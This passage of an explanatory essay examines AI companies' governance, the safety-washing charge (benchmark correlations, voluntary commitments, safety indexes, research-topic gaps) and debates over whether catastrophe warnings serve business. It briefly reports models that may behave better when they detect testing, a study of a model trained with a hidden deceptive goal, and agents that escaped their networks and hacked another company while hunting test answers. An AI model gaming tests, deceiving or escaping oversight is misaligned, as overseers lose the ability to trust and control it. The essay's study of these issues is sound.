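The companies' best reply is that a tolerant court also protects cautious directors. If the directors of an ordinary company shelved its best product to protect strangers, they might have to explain to a court how this served the shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can say that protecting strangers is part of their job. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, according to NDTV Profit. Axios suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for the stock, which they would do only if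 they took the warning seriously.

Both sides are largely right. The law permits directors to put safety first but does not require it, so the status is valuable when directors want to be careful and nearly useless otherwise.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, did so in 2024, around the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. In Delaware, the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes must approve the change, unless the company's charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have enough votes, but they would also need the approval of the board, and the trust chooses most of the directors.

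### Founder control without a trust

Other founders also control listed companies, as Anthropic's do. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with the one at the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. The Times shows that protected control can serve a purpose besides profit. But the family owns a valuable stake in the newspaper, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust's share in Anthropic is worth nothing.

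Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, so investors pressing for more caution could not win a vote that he opposed. No outside body chooses the company's directors. For years, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, The Straits Times reports. The case is about social media, but the voting rules would work the same way for a proposal about AI.

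Musk has similar control of SpaceX, and therefore of xAI. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never announced its members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. No outside trustee or foundation can overrule the founders at any of these companies, so the public depends on the founders' judgment and on the law.

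Anthropic divides its founders' control among seven people, which The Straits Times contrasts with Musk's position at SpaceX. The others can outvote one founder who becomes reckless, but the division is a weaker check on a financial interest they all share. Their holdings are nearly equal, so a delay that cost one of them $1 billion would cost the others almost the same. They have also worked closely together for years, which makes it less likely that four of them would outvote the other three.

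### Whether founders' control protects safety or only founders

Anthropic presents the founders' votes as protection for its mission, saying in its prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic also says in the filing that the voting structure could make an unwanted merger or a campaign to remove directors harder. Without it, a group of investors could try to sell Anthropic to a company that cared less about safety.

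But the trust could already choose most of the board, so investors could not have taken over the company just by winning the other seats. The Class F share adds control of those seats and the power to defeat any merger or proposal that other shareholders support. This makes the founders' position much more secure, but it adds protection for safety decisions only when the founders are more cautious than their investors.

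This assumption is plausible for now but could stop being true. The founders left OpenAI over safety, and most people who buy a stock want its price to rise. But if a pension fund became worried about Anthropic's models and proposed that outside experts approve every release, the founders could defeat the proposal by casting all their votes against it, even if every other Class A shareholder supported it. Protos reports that Anthropic tells buyers they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote," which applies even to shareholders who want more caution.

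Investors can also put pressure on the company by selling their shares. Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business pressure, and shareholders now have no way to force him to, but the Class F share does not protect the company or its founders from a falling share price.

The trust is the only one of Anthropic's safeguards that could stop the founders if they themselves became reckless. It would be more convincing if the trustees could hire their own technical experts, if employees could report concerns to them without going through management, and if Anthropic plainly published exactly who can overrule the trustees and by what vote.

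## Safety-washing: what the charge means and what supports it

People outside an AI company mostly learn about its safety work from what the company publishes, such as test results, research papers and promises. Critics call this material safety-washing when they think it makes the company look safer than it is. The term means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a company's priority.

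The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels saved water, but it also cut the hotels' laundry costs, and Westerveld concluded that profit was often the real aim. By 2022, writers on internet forums about AI risk were accusing AI companies of the same thing.

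### What an accuser has to show

An accuser has to show both that a company's actions don't match what it says or implies, and that the company gave people a misleading impression of its safety. Suppose a company promises to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the test for its newest one. If it admits this at the launch, it has broken its promise but misled nobody. Or suppose it runs the test and clearly reports that the model gave some dangerous help, but customers assume that any tested model is safe. They have the wrong impression even though the company did what it said it would.

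Safety-washing differs from lying because it can consist entirely of true statements. An egg carton with a picture of a meadow on it may contain no false statement, but the picture may lead shoppers to think the hens live better than they do. Safety-washing can also be unintentional, since a company's staff may sincerely believe the flattering impression they give.

Safety-washing also differs from honest failure. If a company tests a model carefully, describes the tests accurately and releases a model that still causes harm, it has made a mistake. The charge of safety-washing becomes fair if the company keeps saying the model is safe after learning of the problem. Ordinary marketing isn't safety-washing either. A carmaker that advertises good brakes is selling safety, and there is nothing wrong with that if the brakes are good.

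A harder case is a true safety result that a company publishes mainly for publicity. Suppose a new model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and the company announces this a week before the launch to get good press. If it describes the result accurately, this is not safety-washing. The public has learned something true, and condemning the company for its motive would discourage others from publishing. But suppose the company ran ten tests, the model did badly on nine, and the company published only this one under the heading "our safest model yet". Readers would assume that the other results were similar. The best evidence of safety-washing would be the nine unpublished results, which outsiders usually cannot see.

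### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first attempt to measure one form of the practice, in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. The paper studies benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

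The researchers started with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and the results of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored zero and every benchmark had the same spread. They then combined the results into one capabilities score for each model:

capabilities score = (weight 1 × result 1) + (weight 2 × result 2) + … + (weight 12 × result 12).

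They used a standard method, principal component analysis, to weight the benchmarks so that the combined score spread the models out as much as possible. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so this single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For example, Meta's Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

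They next ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% when the rankings are identical, around zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. With five models whose rankings match except that the top two swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is

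1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%.

For comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, is 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
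| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting computer-generated prompts that try to get around safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
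| Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. Scores on them also tended to rise with spending. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with the amount of computing used to train a model, so a company could probably raise its score just by training a bigger model. The more capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, which is more worrying. For weapons knowledge this is almost unavoidable, since a model that can answer more biology questions can usually answer more dangerous ones.

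Tests with similar purposes can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. One common measure of this, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it adds the calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. Suppose that model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, while model B answers 95% correctly and always says it is 85% sure. A lower score is better:

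Model A: (0.60 − 0.60)² + (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.24

Model B: (0.95 − 0.85)² + (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.06

Model B gets the better score, but only model A's stated confidence is accurate. A company that advertised B's score as proof that its stated confidence was accurate would mislead people, even though the score itself is correct.

The researchers say Google DeepMind made this kind of mistake when it reported results from some of the questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety. The benchmark's designers had included those questions as a comparison, to check whether a model could answer when the text gave enough information. Scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

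Ren and colleagues blame three processes for safety-washing. One is "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Another is public relations, in which companies report convenient benchmarks to look responsible, especially when regulators or the public are watching. The third is fundraising, in which researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. Only the public relations explanation depends on a company's commercial interests, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how common any of the three is.

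Dan Hendrycks, who came up with the idea for the study, had also helped create several of the benchmarks it tested. Some of these, such as WMDP, came out well, but ETHICS came out badly, which is some evidence that the study wasn't biased in favor of his work.

The results show that companies could easily mislead people with these benchmarks, but not that any have. A benchmark that tracks ability can also measure something valuable. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients in that respect, even if it improved only because it got smarter. The company would be wrong only if it credited the improvement to its safety work. The correlations come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the researchers advise rechecking them as training methods change.

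Newer models may also be able to detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's draft prospectus said this possibility places a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess its models' safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will score as safer than it is, even on a benchmark unrelated to general ability.

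### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on risks and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Apple made the same commitments in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from insiders. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only when they found enough evidence.

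OpenAI did best with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore averaged only about

(17% × 16) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%.

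A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies may keep quiet about their defenses to avoid helping thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Apple had only about five months to act, and some of the other companies largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

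The low scores are therefore weak evidence of safety-washing and better evidence that nobody had arranged for the public to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The companies got credit as soon as they made the commitments, but the White House set up no system for monitoring compliance. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

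### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how well they manage the risks of AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence covered the period up to June 3, 2026, and came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

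The table shows the results overall and for two of the six areas. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
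| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety. But a bad grade for safety is not evidence of safety-washing, since a company that openly publishes a weak plan doesn't mislead anyone. Mistral, a French company, came last, but the reviewers also found it the most dismissive of the risks from frontier AI, so it is hard to accuse it of overstating its concern about them.

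OpenAI's C is consistent with its 83.3% for the White House commitments because the two scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had documented what they promised. The institute's reviewers asked whether companies were doing enough, and a company can keep a modest promise without doing enough to be safe.

The index's most direct evidence of a gap between words and actions concerns politics. It concludes that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development, but the reviewers noted that it opposed SB 53, a California AI safety law, and reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's lobbying, and called the company "largely uncooperative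 on policy". Musk personally supported an earlier California bill, but xAI stayed silent on most policy questions.

These examples vary in strength. A company can want regulation and still oppose a badly written bill, so the reasons it gives matter. The case against it is stronger if it keeps opposing the kinds of rules its leaders say they want. xAI's silence is weaker evidence, because Musk never said he spoke for the company on every bill.

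The reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A company that truthfully says outside experts tested its model can still mislead readers if it leaves out such details, because they might assume that the testing came before anyone relied on the model and that the testers had no financial tie to the company.

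The index raises the charge of safety-washing against companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the difference is marginal for the largest risks. The grades partly support this. Anthropic got a better overall grade than OpenAI, but both got a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers were also unimpressed by good results on safety benchmarks. At least one compared passing them to showing "basic functionality", and several noted that companies with good scores had still released products linked to serious harm.

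The institute takes a side. It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the 37 indicators also measure cooperation or agreement with campaigners: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

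Reviewers who are very worried about AI would probably mark every company down, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. But they might also favor companies whose leaders talk about danger as they do, which could help Anthropic. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. On the other hand, the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, which may have made some grades too generous. Readers who distrust the grades can still check the underlying facts, such as which laws a company opposed.

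### Safety's share of Anthropic's computing

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides one of the few direct measurements of a company's safety effort. It is the source of the earlier figure that about 6% of the company's AI research computing went to safety. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the sample week ran from July 13 to 20, and safety's share was about 12% for AI-driven research and development.

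Anthropic made these measurements itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company describes them as conservative estimates. A stricter or looser definition of safety could change the figures considerably. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the computing as going to "safety monitoring", which sounds narrower than safety work as a whole.

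A small share of Anthropic's computing is still a lot of money. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying the 6% share to that amount gives

$5.93 billion × 6% ≈ $356 million

in six months. This is only a rough guide, because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion includes some computing that was not for research and development.

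The total cost of Anthropic's safety work, including staff, is not public. The draft prospectus gave no figure for it, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

The 6% figure would support a charge of safety-washing if Anthropic had led people to expect much more, but Anthropic corrected any such impression by publishing the figure itself. It would be unfair to treat a company that publishes nothing as more honest. Anthropic has suggested that other companies regularly release similar measurements. If they did, outsiders could compare companies and see whether safety's share falls under commercial pressure.

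### Which safety research companies choose

A company can spend heavily on safety research and still choose the topics that suit its business. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, placing each under the topic that fitted it best.

| Topic | Papers |
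| --- | --- |
| Training models with better human feedback | 31 |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Building models that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building deceptive or otherwise misbehaving models to study | 1 |
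| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developers | 0 |

They also considered what companies stand to gain from safety research. It can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback, the most popular topic, clearly makes products more useful. In the main technique, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they like. Researchers developed it as a safety method, and it also made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to embarrass their owners.

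Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies would probably have little incentive to take up later: safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and models deliberately made to misbehave. Anthropic had done some work on the last topic. Vox reports that in 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible, to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception.

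The three companies published no safety papers on interacting AI systems in the two and a half years counted. That gap looks more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their networks and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. More research on how agents behave together might not have prevented this, and the companies may have done such research without publishing it or after the count ended.

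The pattern suggests that commercial incentives influence which safety problems companies work on, but it does not show that the work is fake. The second most popular topic, understanding what happens inside models, has a less obvious commercial payoff than human feedback, although it could help companies comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. The charge of safety-washing would be fair if a company used its many papers on profitable topics to imply that it was covering the main dangers.

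### How the companies reply

AI companies can answer that critics are wrong to treat safety and capabilities as opposites, because work on capabilities often makes models safer. Training on human feedback is a good example, and Delaney and colleagues agree that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic's argument for building advanced models itself also has some force, because a company cannot use a model too simple to deceive anyone to test whether training removes sophisticated deception.

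This reply is convincing for some harms. A model that understands instructions better is less likely to delete a customer's files by accident. But the same improvement can make a model more useful to someone planning an attack. More capable models are also likely to get more work, so even accidents could increase. Suppose that a new model makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task as the old one, and customers give it five times as many tasks. The total number of dangerous mistakes rises to

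0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times

the old level. The company could truthfully say that the new model is safer per task, although it does more harm overall.

Ren and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which developers should claim a safety improvement only if it is larger than what making the model more capable would have produced. A company could show this by comparing two versions of the same model, with and without a new safety method, or by reporting how closely scores on its chosen benchmark track general ability. Either would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

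Companies can also reply that secrecy is sometimes necessary, because publishing the details of a safeguard may help people defeat it. This is a good reason not to make the details public, but a company can still show them to trusted outsiders. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that the evaluators can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

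How much this helps will depend on who sets the evaluators' terms. Hindustan Times reports that Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's center for testing AI models, has complained that the companies are drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the center. Evaluators could catch a company that publishes one good result and hides nine bad ones, but only if they can see all ten and are free to tell the public.

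## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies' business

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI because fear is good for business, which is almost the opposite of safety-washing. The accusation spread in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risks and Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for AI companies to slow down. President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia later called such warnings "cheap" and "made up", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

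Critics disagree about how the warnings are supposed to help the companies. Some say they advertise the product, some that they distract people from the harm AI already does, and others that they persuade governments to shut out competitors. One of these claims could be true of a company without the others being true.

### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of extinction work as advertisements. His argument, from Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, runs roughly as follows:

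1. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. A technology that could kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily powerful.
3. So a company that warns of extinction also advertises its product.

Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends them to be, but he does not accuse anyone of lying. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, goes further. According to NDTV Profit, he calls the claim that AI could wipe out humanity "ridiculous" and says companies make it because it brings publicity and convinces investors that their technology is powerful.

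Outsiders can also advertise a product by warning about it. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as a threat. For example, a journalist who warns that AI will soon replace every lawyer is also telling law firms that the product works.

Whether warnings of catastrophe help the companies' business depends on how audiences react, which neither Serazio nor Ng has measured. Serazio's research even suggests that the warnings don't help with consumers, because the companies' advertising promises convenience. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with AI helping people organize book clubs or write eulogies.

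Investors might react differently, but a warning could also put them off. Suppose that an investor sees a 5% chance that a company will one day be worth $20 trillion, and a 10% chance that governments will stop it first. Ignoring every other outcome, the company is worth

5% × $20 trillion × 90% = $0.9 trillion.

A frightening speech convinces the investor that the technology is more powerful, which raises the 5% figure to 8%. If the speech also raises the chance of government action to 40%, the company is worth $0.96 trillion, slightly more than before. If it raises that chance to 50%, the company is worth $0.8 trillion, so the speech has cost shareholders money.

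Amodei warns about both misuse and loss of control, but warnings about misuse make better advertisements. A model that could design a virus sounds skillful, while one that ignores its instructions and breaks into another company's computers also sounds unreliable, and businesses want software that does what they tell it to.

*The Doomsday Moat*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, argues that AI will be useful but can't earn the returns investors have been promised, so the industry has made extinction part of its pitch. If so, companies should sound more alarmed as their finances get worse. In 2026, their warnings got louder while Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, although its computing bills were growing too. The essay also acknowledges that the industry did not invent the extinction argument. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described AI as a potential global catastrophe in 2008,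 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### Distraction from present harms

An essay in the British magazine Prospect presents the talk of extinction as a distraction. Critics who hold this view reason that:

1. The public and its representatives can deal with only so many problems at once.
2. AI already does harm, for example by spreading false content, copying creative work, using large amounts of energy and concentrating power in a few companies.
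3. Talk of extinction takes attention away from these harms.
4. So the talk protects companies from rules that would cost them money now.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in the essay that people who build regulations around a "future fantasy" neglect the technology in front of them.

Experiments published in 2025 tested the third step, at least for the public. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Polling from autumn 2026 fits this result. Figures from the pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, show that 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years and 64% thought it could threaten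 humanity's survival, so many people must worry about both.

This is good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out other fears. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, since a committee that spends the spring on biological weapons might have no time left for copyright. But Amodei is a poor example of someone using extinction to distract from other harms, because he also talks often about job losses, which are much closer to his customers' daily lives.

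In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender complains instead that journalists treat people in the AI industry as the natural experts, whether they are excited or terrified, and everyone else as skeptics. This criticism holds even if the warnings distract nobody. An engineer may know better than anyone how a model was trained, but predicting its effects on society also takes knowledge of economics, politics and security.

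### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the regulated firms to suit themselves. Critics who accuse AI companies of it usually argue that:

1. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would be expensive to follow.
2. Large companies could afford them more easily than startups, universities and groups that give their models away.
3. Frightened governments are more likely to impose such rules.
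4. So the largest companies gain by frightening governments.

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. According to TVW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers capture and centralized control of AI "the biggest danger" because AI will come to control the information people receive. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson claims in the podcast *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic wants Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before free models catch up.

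The companies have a business motive for warning of catastrophe, since several competitors release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that the best of these were about four months behind the leading closed American models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors. He also said he thought many of the views about safety were "very genuinely held".

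Companies could also benefit from a slowdown that shut nobody out. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that some people believe the calls for a slowdown are motivated by a wish to spend less on a race that no company can win. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, a group of companies that agree to compete less. The earlier example of a two-company race makes it plausible that companies would benefit, but it assumes the danger is real. Both companies earned more by slowing down together only because that made a catastrophe less likely.

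### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, called all three accusations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For expert opinion, Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about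 the danger in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Alexander adds that several researchers have quit AI companies to raise the alarm, some at great personal sacrifice.

The survey is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear, though worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. The figures Alexander quotes show that many outsiders are worried, but they do not compare academics with company staff, so they do not establish that outsiders are "just as concerned". LeCun, the third winner, is not worried. Alexander notes that he runs a $3 billion AI company, so the most prominent skeptic also has a financial interest.

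David Karpf accepts that the warnings are sincere but rejects them. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf 2026) argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up online around Yudkowsky's writing. If people learned a belief from the same few books and blogs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even if nobody paid them to hold it. This is a fair point about the staff of safety organizations, but a survey of 1,580 conference researchers reaches far beyond that community.

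Alexander's evidence about the founders is harder to dispute. On October 27, 2013, Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed how to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate, which is recognizably the same idea as his 2026 proposal.

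Other founders also stated their views early:

| Founder | What he said | His position at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, 2013 | Discussed how to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI | No job in technology |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | Compared building AI to summoning a demon | Ran Tesla and SpaceX, and had invested in DeepMind |
| Sam Altman, February 2015 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Ran Y Combinator, ten months before OpenAI began |
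| Dario Amodei, 2017 | Feared an arms race between AI developers | Employee of OpenAI, then a nonprofit |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2017 | Called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible | Ran Facebook, now Meta |

Amodei's basic warning hardly changed as his stake in AI companies grew from nothing in 2013 to about $26 billion in December 2026, so money can't have been his original reason for it. Zuckerberg was skeptical of such warnings before AI became central to Meta's business. Anyone who treats Amodei's early statements as evidence that he is sincere should treat Zuckerberg's the same way.

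Early statements are less useful for judging what happened later. Thousands of people worried about AI in 2013, and the few who became billionaires had decided that the right response was to build it. Amodei's wealth did not cause his fear, but it could have affected how he chose to respond or made him less willing to reconsider that choice.

Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* story about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei had hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of a meeting, but it fits the interest in money that Brockman expressed in his journal that year.

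The public's reaction gives some support to Alexander's claim that such a plot would be foolish. thezvi quotes a report of a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, so a company that frightens voters to get friendly rules might get a ban instead. But companies do sometimes adopt foolish political strategies, as the 2026 elections showed. thezvi also says that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage employees from speaking publicly about extinction. This is evidence against the claim that the companies want as much fear as possible, but a company might still want its chief executive to give measured warnings while it keeps blunter ones quiet.

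Alexander has a good answer to people who say the founders are pretending, but not to Serazio. Serazio's argument works just as well if every warning is sincere, because a sincere warning can also lead to rules that favor the person who gave it.

### Danger as a reason to build first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries that sincere warnings help AI companies in another way. In a later post, Alexander argued against the view that worried employees should quit at once and alert the public. Vitalik's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) says Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik replies that people who simply want America to dominate have, in effect, the same plan. In both cases, the argument is that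 AI is dangerous, so the good side must get it first.

This reasoning is older than Anthropic. In another post, Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to bring the world's AI talent together under leaders who cared about safety, so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to control AI, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Each group cited the danger as a reason to start another company, and the number of companies in the race grew.

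Warnings of catastrophe help an AI company recruit talented people who would otherwise refuse to work on AI, and give them a reason to stay when they have doubts. This may be the warnings' most valuable effect on the company's business.

### Which laws the companies supported

If AI companies warn of catastrophe to get strict rules, they should support such rules when legislators propose them. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic.

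| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024): safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut down models that cost over $100 million to train | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| SB 53 (California, signed in 2025): published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Opposed it | Endorsed it |
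| RAISE Act (New York, signed in 2025): similar duties | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version |
| Federal limits on state AI laws | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025 |

OpenAI's record does not fit the capture theory well. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, which would have helped established companies. But OpenAI then opposed both California bills, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In *AIs and alignment with human values*, Belshaw quotes an accusation that the company lobbied for less regulation while publicly asking for more. OpenAI seems to have been trying to avoid rules, as companies ordinarily do, more than to burden competitors. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported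 it, although it would have applied to xAI.

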